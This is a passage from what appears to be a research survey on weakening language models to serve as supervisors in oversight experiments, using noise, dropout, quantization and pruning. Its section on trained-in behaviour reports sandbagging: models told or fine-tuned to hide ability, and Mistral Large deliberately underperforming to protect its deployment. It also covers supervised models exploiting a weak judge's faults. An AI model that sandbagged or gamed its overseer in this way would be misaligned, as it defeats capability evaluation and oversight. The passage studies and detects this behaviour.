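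Individual verdicts can vary between runs even when average accuracy is steady. *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference* (2026) tested 19 transformers with random parts of the network switched off, running each test item 100 times. The model deberta-v3-small had an average accuracy of 79.6% with a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points. This could happen even if the model answered different questions correctly each time.

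If the noise is redrawn for each vote, taking several votes can also undo some of the handicap. Suppose such a judge has a 60% chance of being right on every question, and its errors are independent. The majority of nine votes would be right about 73% of the time. A judge with fixed weight noise would cast the same vote nine times and gain nothing. If an experiment averages several verdicts, as the DeepMind debate experiment did with eight votes per solution, the researchers should measure the capability gap after averaging.

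Fixed noise is better for studying whether a supervised model learns to exploit its supervisor, because the faults stay in place long enough to be learned. Researchers can check for this by training the supervised model against one noised copy and then having copies noised with other seeds judge its work. If all the copies were equally accurate before training, but the first now approves much more of the work than the others do, the supervised model has probably learned the first copy's particular faults.

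One option in between is to draw a single noise vector and add it to the activations at every token, which shifts them all in the same direction. Shahani and Scheutz report that Clymer and colleagues injected such a vector into a middle layer. Another option is to reset the seed before each question. This makes fresh noise repeatable, but a small change to the prompt can still lead to an unrelated error.

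The effect of the noise also depends on whether the software caches intermediate results for earlier tokens, as most programs do, or recomputes them. With caching, the program draws noise for the prompt once and reuses the distorted results for the whole reply. Without caching, it draws new noise for the prompt at every new token. The two settings produce different supervisors at the same σ, so a study should report which one it used.

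### Why σ does not carry over between models

Suppose a model has 32 layers and a researcher adds independent noise with σ = 0.005 at each. If the noise simply added up, the variances would sum, and the total standard deviation would be:

0.005 × √32 ≈ 0.028

This is a useful first estimate, but the real effect depends on the ratio of noise to signal, because each layer normalises its input, rescaling it to a standard size before using it. Activations tend to grow from layer to layer as each layer adds its output. Suppose they typically measure 0.05 at the first layer and 2 near the last. Noise of 0.005 is then 10% of the signal at the start and 0.25% near the end. Errors caused by the 10% noise in the first layers carry through to later ones, so the effect can be larger than the accumulated noise of 0.028, only 1.4% of the final activations, would suggest.

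Later layers can amplify or dampen these mistakes, and a simple sum accounts for neither effect. The result also depends on where the noise is added. Adding it to the outputs of both the attention mechanism and the feed-forward network in each layer means 64 draws instead of 32, which raises the simple sum to 0.04.

In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) added noise in both of these places and measured how much eight models could tolerate. They showed a model two sentences on different topics, such as animals and cities, and disturbed the activations of one sentence at every layer. Then they asked an easy question, such as which sentence was about animals. The table shows the highest setting they tested before accuracy fell below 95%, for noise and for dropout, which sets random activations to zero.

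| Model | Noise (σ) | Dropout rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.004 | 0.52 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.010 | 0.46 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.014 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| Olmo3.1-32B | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.27 | 0.86 |

The most tolerant model withstood almost 70 times as much noise as the least tolerant. Size does not explain the difference, since Qwen3-14B tolerated far more than the larger Mistral-Small-24B. Shahani and Scheutz found an even wider spread, using values of 0.002 to 0.0035 for Qwen2 7B and 0.90 to 1.0 for Gemma-2 27B. For Llama-3.1 8B, the only model in both studies, they used 0.0070 to 0.0095, which is close to the limit of 0.010 in the table.

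Shahani and Scheutz found these values by trying different orders of magnitude, then narrowing the range to where scores changed but the text stayed readable. With Qwen2.5 they found no suitable range, because the model went straight from coherent refusals to incoherent or empty output. A small increase in noise may therefore change a model's behavior abruptly.

A judge that has to evaluate a long argument with noise on every token will probably fail at a lower σ than the limits in the table, which come from a very easy question with noise on only one sentence. The limits are therefore not recommended noise levels for a supervisor.

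One way to make doses more comparable is to scale the noise to the activations. *NoisyCoconut* (2026), which uses noise to generate varied lines of reasoning, sets:

‖ε‖ = σ‖h‖

Here h is the list of activations, and the double bars denote its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If h has 4,096 entries with a typical size of 0.5, its length is 0.5 × √4,096 = 32. With σ = 0.2, the noise has a length of 6.4, or about 0.1 per entry. At a layer where the activations are four times as large, the noise is also four times as large. In the paper's tests, noise at σ = 0.2 reduced accuracy by 2–5%.

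Relative noise corrects for the overall size of the activations but not for how they are distributed. If a few entries are very large, they account for most of the activation vector's length, and noise scaled to that length can be much larger than the smaller entries. Models can also differ in how well their later layers recover from the noise. A study should therefore report σ, whether it is absolute or relative, and the typical size of the activations at each noised layer.

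Noise can break a model's answers while its activations stay a normal size, so activation size is not a reliable measure of the damage. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) added noise to models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly. At noise amplitudes of 2 and 4, one of these models, LoopUS, kept activations of normal size even though the noise had broken 71–89% of its answers.

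### Dropout and zeroing

Dropout is a training technique that sets each activation to zero with probability p and divides the rest by 1 − p, which keeps the average unchanged. Programs normally turn it off after training, but a researcher can leave it on to weaken a supervisor, with p as the dose. An activation of size x then has a standard deviation of:

x√(p/(1 − p))

At p = 0.1, the disturbance is a third of x, and at p = 0.5 it equals x. Because the disturbance is proportional to the activation, dropout needs no separate adjustment for models or layers with larger activations. The dropout limits in the table run from 0.46 to 0.86, which is a disturbance of about 0.9 to 2.5 times the activation. They are much closer together than the noise limits, probably because of this proportionality. A dropout rate is therefore a better starting point than an absolute σ for a new model, though the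 researcher still has to test the result.

Dropout normally zeroes a new random set of units on each pass, so it makes the supervisor inconsistent, as fresh noise does. A researcher who wants a stable supervisor can zero the same units every time. The dose is then the share of units zeroed, and each random set gives a different supervisor, as each seed does with weight noise. Zeroing one unit may have no effect while zeroing another does serious damage, so ability can fall unevenly as the dose rises. Doses are easier to compare if each higher dose keeps the units already zeroed and adds more.

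Yang and colleagues preferred Gaussian noise to dropout, pruning and zeroing. They argue that it is graded and continuous, can be applied layer by layer, and preserves the statistical structure of the activations while making the signal less clear. The claim that it preserves this structure is doubtful. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared adding Gaussian noise to the representations of words in a model's input with swapping the words for similar ones. One early part of the network appeared to harm performance with noise but not with swapped words. The paper suggests that this may be because noise gives layers inputs unlike any they normally receive and so breaks their internal mechanisms. A noised supervisor may therefore fail in ways that a model that simply knew less would not.

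### A supervisor may notice its own impairment

Fornasiere and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether models can tell that someone has disturbed their activations, and they designed their comprehension test as a control. To answer the main question, they showed each model two sentences, disturbed its activations on one of them, and asked which one. At high enough settings, all eight models were right at least about 80% of the time, and most were always right. The method also worked when the prompt did not announce the disturbance beforehand.

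The comprehension test makes it unlikely that the models simply chose the disturbed sentence whatever the question, because that sentence was the wrong answer about half the time and the models still answered correctly. All eight models began to identify the disturbed sentence at a lower noise level than the one at which they began to fail simple comprehension questions. Llama3.1-8B, for example, began to identify it more often than chance just above σ = 0.003 and still answered the comprehension questions correctly at σ = 0.010.

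In a harder version, the models saw a single sentence and had to say whether it had been disturbed. Without disturbance, no model said yes more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest noise setting for each model, most models said yes at least 95.9% of the time, and at the highest dropout setting, at least 66%. Olmo3.1-32B rarely said yes, although it was good at picking the disturbed sentence out of two. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it can't detect the noise.

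Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B could to some extent name the type of disturbance without being shown examples, and their accuracy rose as the disturbance got stronger. When the options were "masking" and "jitter", Qwen3-32B correctly labelled noise as "jitter" up to 86.7% of the time. None of the 50 pairs of control labels produced the same pattern. Most of the other models learned to distinguish dropout from noise after seeing labelled examples.

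A supervisor that detects its impairment may change its behaviour. It might defer to the supervised model more often, decline to give a verdict, or check the work more carefully than usual. A naturally weaker model has no added impairment to detect, so an oversight method could look better or worse with a noised supervisor for reasons unrelated to ability. Fornasiere and colleagues raise a related concern that models could recognise dropout as a sign of training and behave differently as a result.

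Their experiments do not show that a noised supervisor would react in any of these ways. They asked about the disturbance directly, read only the model's next token, left the rest of the prompt clean, and did not test weight noise. A judge with noise on every token has no clean text for comparison. Researchers can check for a reaction by comparing how often the judge defers or abstains with and without noise, and by searching its reasoning for remarks about being impaired. They should ask it directly only after it has given its verdict, because the question could influence the judgement.

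### Noised supervisors in small networks

The closest published experiments use networks far smaller than a language model. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a randomly generated five-layer network with eight inputs and 16 outputs to define the correct representation of the data. They made a weak supervisor by adding noise with σ = 0.05 to every weight in one copy of this network, and a stronger student by adding noise with σ = 0.01 to another.

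They then ran weak-to-strong training on 100 tasks, fitting only a final layer in each network: the supervisor's on correct answers, the student's on the supervisor's labels. Their theory predicts, apart from small error terms:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the supervisor's. If the supervisor's error is 0.9 and the misfit is 0.3, the student's error should be at most 0.6. In the noised networks, the student's error was lower than the supervisor's by almost exactly the misfit. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two noise levels, so that the student was the weaker network, its accuracy fell by about the misfit.

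The theory covers numerical predictions scored by squared error and does not extend to verdicts such as "correct" or "incorrect". In the experiments on molecules, the weak supervisors were smaller transformers with less training, without added noise.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) repeats the small-network set-up with a different error measure and much stronger noise (σ = 9 for the supervisor and 0.1 for the student). Its language-model experiments also use separate weak and strong models.

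In both small-network set-ups, the supervisor's final layer was trained after the noise was added, so it could learn to compensate for some of the damage. Anyone who builds a noised language model to label examples also has to choose whether to add the noise before or after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on correct answers after adding weight noise may repair some of the damage, and adding the noise last avoids this.

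## Which abilities noise removes first

Whether noise produces a usable supervisor depends on which abilities it removes first. Random noise doesn't target any particular ability, but some abilities tolerate more error than others. Long chains of reasoning should suffer early because every step has to be right. Suppose noise lowers a model's chance of getting a single step right from 99.5% to 98%. Its accuracy on one-step problems hardly changes. On 50-step problems, if the model never corrects itself, its accuracy falls from about 78% (0.995^50) to about 36% (0.98^50).

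The experiments partly support this. But each measured only one or two abilities, and they used different models and kinds of noise, so no single experiment shows the full order in which noise removes abilities.

### Multi-step reasoning and arithmetic

In the first version of their paper, from May 2025, Shahani and Scheutz tested a reasoning model on 15 problems from that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The model was a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek had trained on the written reasoning of its much larger R1 model (distillation). The researchers added noise to the activations at every layer, ran the test five times at each noise level and graded the answers by hand. The model could write up to 16,384 tokens per problem. The table gives the average number of problems in each category.

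| Noise (σ) | Correct | Arithmetic errors | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.004 | 3.2 | 3 | 8.8 |
| 0.005 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| 0.006 | 3.8 | 2 | 9.2 |
| 0.007 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 10.4 |
| 0.008 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 11.8 |
| 0.009 | 1.4 | 1 | 12.6 |

With noise up to σ = 0.006, the model solved about as many problems as it did without noise. From 0.007 on, it solved fewer than half as many. Shahani and Scheutz conclude that its reasoning stayed "largely intact". They read the answers and found that most still set up equations, took steps in a sensible order and applied suitable formulas, with mistakes mainly in arithmetic or substitution. That may fairly describe how the answers read, but at the three highest noise levels the model had lost most of its ability to solve the problems.

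The unfinished answers make the figures hard to interpret. Even without noise, the model ran out of tokens on 10 of the 15 problems, so its baseline score depends on five finished answers. Low noise slightly reduced the number of unfinished answers. Shahani and Scheutz attribute this to noise breaking the loops in which the model kept rechecking its work. The benefit disappeared at noise levels above 0.006.

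The damage appears at much lower noise levels if only finished answers are counted. Without noise, the model got 4 out of 5 finished answers right (80%), but at σ = 0.004 it got only 3.2 out of 6.2 right (52%). The total number of correct answers barely changed because the model finished more problems. The extra problems may have been harder, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable.

The sample is also very small. The baseline counts are whole numbers, which suggests the model gave the same answers in all five runs, so the repeats added no information. A score of 4 has a standard error of about √(15 × 0.27 × 0.73) ≈ 1.7 problems as an estimate of how the model would do on 15 other problems of this kind. The differences among the first four rows could easily be chance. The drop that starts at noise level 0.007 is more credible because it lasts for three noise levels.

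The "arithmetic errors" column covers more than arithmetic. The three categories always add up to 15, so every finished wrong answer has to go into that column. In one answer printed in the paper, the model is running without noise and has to add up the number bases b in which 17 divides 97. It writes 97 in base b as 9b² + 7 instead of 9b + 7, then calculates correctly from there and gets 915 instead of 70. In another, at σ = 0.009, the model adds up the sides of a triangle correctly but has already assumed "for simplicity" that two of them meet at a right angle. A right angle would give a quadrilateral inside the triangle an area of 624, but the problem states that the area is 288. Both are errors in setting up the problem, the part of reasoning that noise supposedly spared.

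In a follow-up experiment closer to a supervisor's task, Shahani and Scheutz placed partly wrong working before each problem to see whether the model would correct it. It corrected about 83% of the visible errors both without noise and at low noise. They had seen the model correct itself more often under noise, and they concluded from this test that it did so because it had more errors to correct.

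The result suggests that low noise may damage a model's own calculations more than its ability to spot a mistake in someone else's. Testing how many problems a judge can solve would then overstate how much the noise had weakened it as a judge. The appearance of the text is no better a guide, because some fluent answers contained uncorrected arithmetic errors and some messy ones reached the right result after the model openly corrected itself.

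### Simple comprehension and facts

Models seem to tolerate more noise on easy questions than on hard mathematics. Llama3.1-8B, from which DeepSeek built its distilled model, still passed the comprehension test by Fornasiere and colleagues at σ = 0.010, a higher noise level than any in the table above. But that test added noise to only one sentence, while the mathematics problems required thousands of tokens, all with noise, which must account for part of the difference.

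In one example from *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, noise damaged the rest of a model's answer while the key fact was still correct. Asked which town in Virginia is home to the Central Intelligence Agency, the small model Ouro-1.4B answered "Langley" without noise and gave the same sentence at noise amplitudes of 0.5 and 1. At an amplitude of 2 it still named Langley but added that the agency was "not in Massachusetts", a first sign of damage that a researcher checking only for the right town would have missed. At 4 the answer was incoherent.

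### Language

Yang and colleagues studied how language itself breaks down under noise by comparing a noised model with people who have aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke. Their 88 patients took the Philadelphia Naming Test, which has 175 pictures to name. Most took it many times, and together they gave 165,375 scored answers. The researchers then had LLaVA 1.6, a model that accepts images as well as text, name the same pictures with noise in one of its 40 layers at a time. Across all layers, noise settings and random seeds, the model made about 37 million naming attempts.

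A second model sorted the answers into eight categories. If the picture shows a cat, "dog" is a semantic error, "mat" is a formal error because it only sounds similar, and "rat" is a mixed error because it is close in both meaning and sound. The other five categories are correct answers, unrelated words, nonwords that resemble the right word, nonwords that do not (neologisms), and no response.

The mildest noise lowered the model's accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. The strongest reduced it to 10–25%, and most of the model's other responses were neologisms or blank. To see what happened between these extremes, Yang and colleagues measured how evenly the model spread its probability over all possible next tokens. On their scale, a value near 0 means a few tokens have nearly all the probability, and 1 means every token is equally likely. The average was 0.27 for correct answers, 0.39 for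 semantic and mixed errors, 0.59 for unrelated words, 0.65 for formal errors, 0.70 for no response, 0.75 for nonwords and 0.83 for neologisms.

Stronger noise spread the probability steadily more evenly, so errors in picture naming come to dominate in roughly this order: the model first confuses things that are close in meaning, then gives unrelated words, and finally stops producing words. If the same holds for a judge, mild noise would make it mix up related ideas, such as a necessary and a sufficient condition, well before it started to write nonsense. But naming a picture takes only a word or two, and nobody has shown that judging an argument breaks down in the same order.

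Yang and colleagues also checked whether the model and the patients had trouble with the same pictures. Stethoscopes and microscopes, for example, were hard for both. They measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the order of difficulty is the same for both and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. For correct answers, the correlation was 0.50 with noise and 0.13 without it, so most of the resemblance came from the noise.

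They did the same for each type of error and found correlations of 0.32 to 0.44 for five types. The correlations for formal errors and neologisms were 0.11 and 0.08, neither significantly different from zero. The researchers had predicted this from the model's design. LLaVA processes written text and has no component that represents sounds, so "mat" does not compete with "cat" as it does in a person's mind.

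The model resembles the patients even less in the types of error it makes on hard pictures. Among pictures that got a response, the patients' most frequent type of error never matched the model's. A patient who cannot produce a long word often gets part of it right, but the model tends to give no answer or an invented string. As words got longer, picture difficulty for the model correlated more strongly with difficulty for the patients (0.42 for short words, 0.66 for long ones), but the mix of responses became less similar. The model also failed on some easy pictures, such as a ball or a rake, because it did not recognise the object.

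The paper's account of severe aphasia is less convincing. It states that the most severely affected patients were the hardest to match with any noise setting, but it reports a correlation of −0.75 between match quality and a score that is higher in milder cases. That correlation would mean that the mild cases were the hardest to match.

Which layer received the noise also mattered. Noise in layer 22 produced the closest overall resemblance to patients, but the closest match came from layer 15 for unrelated words, layer 35 for semantic errors and layer 39 for nonwords. The choice of a single layer therefore partly determines which faults the supervisor will have. These layer numbers are unlikely to carry over to other models. Four smaller models that Yang and colleagues tested resembled the patients only about half as closely, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.27, but they ran on different software,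 which may explain some of the difference.

Two models can do poorly on the same questions and still give different wrong answers. Even if a judge weakened with noise loses accuracy on the same questions as a smaller model, a supervised model could find quite different mistakes to exploit in it.

### Trained-in behaviour

A language model gets most of its knowledge and language skills from pretraining on a huge amount of text. Developers then fine-tune it to follow instructions, stay in a role and refuse some requests. Shahani and Scheutz found that noise made most of the models they tested more likely to comply with harmful requests. They suggest that fine-tuning makes only small changes to a model, and that noise can disrupt these changes while leaving the results of pretraining in place.

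To test whether more fine-tuning protects a harmless skill from noise, researchers fine-tuned copies of the small model Gemma 2B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They varied the number of distinct problems and the number of passes through them. More training helped at first, but under strong noise all the copies scored in the same range. An experimenter apparently cannot protect a supervisor's fine-tuning from noise simply by doing more of it. The result is weaker evidence about pretraining, because the copies would also have ended up with similar scores if the noise was strong enough to ruin all arithmetic, whether learned in pretraining or fine-tuning.

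Tice and colleagues separated the two kinds of damage by telling models to answer questions wrongly and then adding noise to their weights. Scores would stay low if the noise destroyed knowledge first, but rise if it first destroyed the model's compliance with the instruction. For each model and test, they calculated an "improvement ratio", the best score of any noised copy divided by the score without noise. The table shows some of the results, including two from models that underperformed for reasons other than a direct instruction.

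| Model and test | Ordinary model | Underperforming model | Reason for underperforming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MMLU | 1.06 | 1.45 | Instruction |
| Mistral-7B, school science | 1.07 | 2.44 | Instruction |
| Phi-3-medium, school science | 1.03 | 10.29 | Instruction |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, GSM8K | 1.00 | 5.00 | Fine-tuning |
| Mistral Large, GSM8K | 1.08 | 1.52 | Incentive |

Across all tests, the ratio was 1.00 to 1.14 for ordinary models and 1.18 to 10.29 for underperforming ones. An ordinary model's ratio can slightly exceed 1 because it comes from the best of about 500 noised copies, and a few will do better than the original by luck. Apart from such cases, ordinary models got worse as the noise increased.

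A high ratio on a multiple-choice test does not prove that the model regained its knowledge. Phi-3-medium's ratio of 10.29 means it originally answered less than 10% of questions correctly, since no noised copy can score above 100%. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so noise could have raised the score a good deal just by making the answers random. GSM8K is better evidence because the model has to produce a number, and guessing rarely works. Noise raised the GSM8K score of every underperforming model that Tice and colleagues tested.

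DeepSeek Math 7B had been fine-tuned to hide its mathematical ability unless the prompt contained a password. Noise did not improve its performance when the password was present.

Mistral Large had a system prompt instructing it to perform as well as possible, but among its files it found a developer's note that it would not be deployed if it did too well at mathematics. It answered 66.6% of 30 problems correctly, and in its reasoning it explained that a right answer might put its deployment at risk. Two noised copies answered all 30 correctly and did not mention the note's incentives in their reasoning. The noise had removed the consideration that lowered the original model's score without impairing its arithmetic.

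The prompts also show that instruction following does not fail all at once. The prompt for the Phi-3 models contained two instructions, to answer wrongly and to reply with a single character. A copy that ignored both would have scored badly, so the improved copies must usually have kept to the format. A model would normally answer a multiple-choice question with a letter anyway, but it would not normally give a wrong answer on purpose. Noise probably first removes the ability to follow instructions that conflict with a model's default behavior, though this is untested. Many instructions to judges are of this kind, including the one in the hidden-story debates to trust only verified quotations.

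All this happens at fairly low noise levels. Tice and colleagues found that scores rose most at a noise level of 0.0004 for Mistral-7B on MMLU, 0.0012 for Llama-3-8B on MMLU and 0.0052 for DeepSeek Math 7B on GSM8K. These levels are below the 0.01 limit for coherent text, so within some range a model keeps its knowledge and still writes coherently but no longer behaves as it was prompted or trained to. Some models, such as Qwen2.5, may have no such range.

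The outcome also depends on the random draw of noise. With Llama-3-8B, a single series of noised copies gave a clear improvement in 61% of cases, compared with 100% for the fine-tuned Mistral-7B. Results also varied by seed in *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, a student project that tried to reproduce the effect. An experimenter who averages over seeds can easily miss a copy that noise has improved.

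### Why concealment might fail first

A theory in *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) fits this pattern. It describes a model by which inputs it can tell apart. A model can imitate one that distinguishes fewer inputs by ignoring some differences, but a model that can't tell two inputs apart must give both the same answer. A model that conceals an ability therefore still makes the distinctions an honest answer needs. If noise disrupts the concealment, the honest answer can reappear, and stronger noise then destroys those distinctions.

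Mahran predicts that weight noise will make a concealing model return to its normal replies, and that its score will rise less on tasks that need more layers of processing. A plausible reason is that noise does more damage when a task uses many layers, so noise strong enough to stop the concealment also weakens the concealed ability. Tice and colleagues similarly warn that the effect may be weaker on harder tests, which may depend on more fragile abilities.

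The existing results cannot confirm or refute the prediction. The improvement ratio was higher on GSM8K, which takes more steps, than on MMLU (1.80 versus 1.45 with Llama-3-8B, and 1.86 versus 1.52 with Mistral-7B), which appears to contradict the prediction. But a ratio depends heavily on the starting score, and a model that writes out its working can spread a long calculation over many tokens without needing more layers for any one of them. A proper test would compare tasks of different depth on which the concealing model starts from the same score and has to answer immediately.

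### Consequences for a noised supervisor

These results suggest that noise may impair a supervisor's good behavior before its knowledge. Suppose a noised judge in one of the hidden-story debates stops following the rule to trust only verified quotations. It will accept whatever the dishonest debater invents, and its accuracy will fall even though it reads as well as before. The researchers would attribute the drop to lost capability, when the judge had only stopped following a rule. Any debate protocol that repeated the rule in each round would then seem to work well with weak judges.

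Researchers can test whether noise first removes a judge's ability to follow rules by adding very easy cases in which only the rule matters, such as a debate where the single decisive quotation is marked as unverified. If the judge starts to fail these cases while still doing well on questions of fact, it is losing that ability first, and keeping activation noise off the instructions may help.

A small amount of noise could make a supervisor more capable. If something in its prompt or training made the original model perform below its ability, the noise may restore some of that ability, and the capability gap would shrink when the experimenter expected it to grow. A score that rises at low noise across several different seeds is a sign of this. The original model's score is then too low to use as the baseline for measuring how much ability the noise has removed.

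## Quantizing and pruning a copy of the model

Engineers compress language models to run them on cheaper hardware. Quantization stores each weight less precisely, and pruning deletes some weights. Engineers try to lose as little ability as possible, but a researcher who wants a weaker model can compress harder with the same tools. Compression gives the copy stable faults, as a fixed draw of weight noise does. But plain rounding or pruning uses no random seed, so each setting produces only one weakened copy, and the researcher can't repeat an experiment with other copies damaged to the same degree.

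### Rounding and deleting weights

Wu, Han and Cai (2026), in *Weaken to Strengthen*, used the simplest form of each method, which needs no data and no training. They split every row of a weight matrix into groups of 128 weights and treat each group separately. If M is the largest absolute weight in a group, rounding to b bits uses the step

Δ = M / (2^(b−1) − 1)

and replaces each weight w with the nearest multiple of that step:

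ŵ = Δ × round(w / Δ)

This leaves 255 possible values at 8 bits, 15 at 4 bits, seven at 3 bits and three at 2 bits.

Magnitude pruning sets a weight to zero if its absolute value is at most τM, where τ is a threshold between 0 and 1. Wu and colleagues then multiply the row by a constant to restore its original vector length.

Suppose a row has six weights and the largest is 0.60. At 3 bits, the step is 0.60 / 3 = 0.20. With τ = 1/6, pruning deletes every weight up to 0.10.

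| Original | Rounded to 3 bits | Pruned at one sixth | Pruned and rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.605 |
| −0.31 | −0.40 | −0.31 | −0.313 |
| 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.222 |
| −0.12 | −0.20 | −0.12 | −0.121 |
| 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods remove the same two weights, because 3-bit rounding sets a weight to zero when its magnitude is less than half a step, or M/6. Rounding also shifts the other weights, while pruning leaves them almost unchanged. If every input to this row is 1, the output is 0.52 with the original weights, 0.20 after rounding and 0.39 after pruning and rescaling.

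The largest possible rounding error is M/14 at 4 bits, M/6 at 3 bits and M/2 at 2 bits, so each bit removed adds more error than the one before. At 2 bits, the weights in the example become 0.60, −0.60 and four zeros.

### A weakened copy as a contrast

Contrastive decoding uses a weak model without making it a supervisor. It compares the probabilities that a strong and a weak model give to each possible next token, and favours tokens to which the strong model gives a much higher probability. Wu and colleagues list later versions that get the weak predictions from the strong model itself, by reading them from an early layer (DoLa), applying dropout or quantization (DCD), or removing layers (PruneCD). These methods make the comparison while the model generates text, whereas *Weaken to Strengthen* makes it during training, so that the improved model runs alone afterwards.

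The original model first writes four answers to each of 3,200 mathematics problems, and does the same for 3,200 coding problems. The original and its weakened copy, both frozen, then score these texts token by token. For a token a after the preceding text s, the training signal is the difference in log-probability:

r(a | s) = log π₀(a | s) − log π_w(a | s)

Here π₀ is the original model's probability and π_w the weakened copy's. A second copy of the original, the student, then trains towards a target that exaggerates the difference:

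target(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) × exp(r(a | s) / α), with α = 2

Suppose only two tokens are possible. The original gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the weakened copy gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The target for the first token is then about 0.69, so the student moves further from the weakened copy than the original was. If the two models give every token the same probability, the target equals the original's probabilities and the student learns nothing.

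The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics competitions and two sets of coding problems, with 3-bit rounding and with pruning at one sixth.

| Model | Original | Trained against rounded copy | Trained against pruned copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 56.0% | 57.9% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 56.0% | 67.2% | 69.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.8% | 57.8% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 76.6% | 76.3% | 81.8% |
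| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.8% | 77.7% | 76.9% |

The average gain is 4.0 percentage points with quantization and 5.5 with pruning. Qwen3.5-4B accounts for about half of each average. Without it, the averages would be about 2.1 and 3.5 points.

Wu and colleagues also varied the strength of the weakening for Qwen3.5-4B and tested the students on problems from the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament.

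| Weakened copy used in training | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.7% |
| 8 bits | 56.0% |
| 3 bits | 68.3% |
| 2 bits | 49.9% |
| Pruned at 1/16 | 60.9% |
| Pruned at 1/8 | 69.4% |
| Pruned at 1/6 | 70.5% |
| Pruned at 1/4 | 54.8% |
| Pruned at 1/2 | 49.6% |

They suggest that a mildly weakened copy differs too little from the original to teach it much, while a badly damaged one differs from it mostly by noise. The useful range is narrow, since raising the pruning threshold from 1/6 to 1/4 changes a 13-point gain into a 3-point loss.

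These scores are the student's. Wu and colleagues do not report how well the weakened copies solve the problems, so the sweep doesn't show how much ability each setting removes. The copy also never judges an answer or labels one as correct. A supervisor's approval counts in favour of an answer, whereas here a token gains probability when the copy rates it as less likely than the original does, so a copy can work well for this purpose and still be useless as a supervisor. In *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026), rounding Qwen3-4B to an average of 2.79 bits per weight reduced its score to zero on five tests that require a written solution or a program. Wu and colleagues' 3-bit copies may be almost as impaired, although that experiment also reduced the precision of the activations and embeddings, which they left unchanged.

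The training results suggest that compression changes more than a model's confidence. When Wu and colleagues replaced the weakened copy of Qwen3-4B with artificially flattened probabilities from the original model, the student improved on neither mathematics nor code. In 64 of the model's mathematics answers, the training signal was also unusually strong in passages that explored an approach or checked a result. Checking passages contained 8.1% of the tokens and about 11% of the signal. Judging involves a lot of checking, so this is a hint that compression may affect the ability that matters most in a supervisor.

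Comparisons between kinds of compression are less certain. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the student scored 75.4% with plain 3-bit rounding and 72.0% with GPTQ, a more careful 3-bit method, compared with 73.4% for the original. Each score comes from 960 answers to 30 problems, which gives a standard error of up to 1.4 points. Wu and colleagues also used this test to choose between methods.

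### How suddenly ability falls

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic measurements of quantization's effects in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*. They tested 76 compressed models on common sense, knowledge and reasoning. They subtracted the score expected from guessing, then calculated what share of the original model's performance remained. The table gives this share for five Qwen3 models compressed with GPTQ, which adjusts the weights not yet rounded to compensate for each rounding error.

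| Bits | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 101% | 101% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 71% | 81% | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| 3 | 31% | 44% | 72% | 81% | 88% |
| 2 | 6% | 4% | 3% | 2% | 8% |

Quantizing the 14B model to 8 or 4 bits barely weakens it, and quantizing it to 2 bits destroys its ability, which leaves only one useful setting. No whole number of bits gives a copy with about half the original's ability.

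The rounding method offers some steps in between. At 3 bits, Qwen3-8B kept 38% of its performance with plain rounding, 83% with either AWQ, which takes account of typical activations, or GPTQ, and 91% with SpQR, which stores the most sensitive weights more precisely. A researcher can also compress only part of the model. Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, rounded a single matrix in the last layer of an 8B reasoning model to 3 bits. It held 0.7% of the weights, but average accuracy on three reasoning tests fell from 65.2% to 48.9%. Another option would be to mix the original and rounded weights:

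w′ = (1 − λ)w + λŵ

Raising λ from 0 to 1 would give as many steps as the researcher wants, although ability need not fall evenly along the way.

A model can keep most of its accuracy even when quantized to a very low average number of bits per weight. Zhang and colleagues tested versions of DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, that leave certain weights unquantized. At an average of 1.58 bits, accuracy fell from 83.1% to 78.7%.

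Pruning gives finer control than quantizing, because a researcher can delete any share of the weights. Zhang and colleagues used SparseGPT to prune a 70B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. SparseGPT picks weights whose removal changes each layer's output as little as possible. They tested the pruned model on AIME 2024, logical deduction (FOLIO), questions about the timing of events (Temporal Sequences) and questions that combine several facts from memory (MuSiQue). The last column is an F1 score, which gives credit for partly matching answers.

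| Weights deleted | AIME | Logic | Timing | Facts (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 78.8% | 100% | 21.8 |
| 30% | 63.3% | 79.3% | 99.6% | 21.4 |
| 40% | 56.7% | 73.9% | 98.8% | 13.8 |
| 50% | 26.7% | 70.9% | 97.2% | 12.8 |
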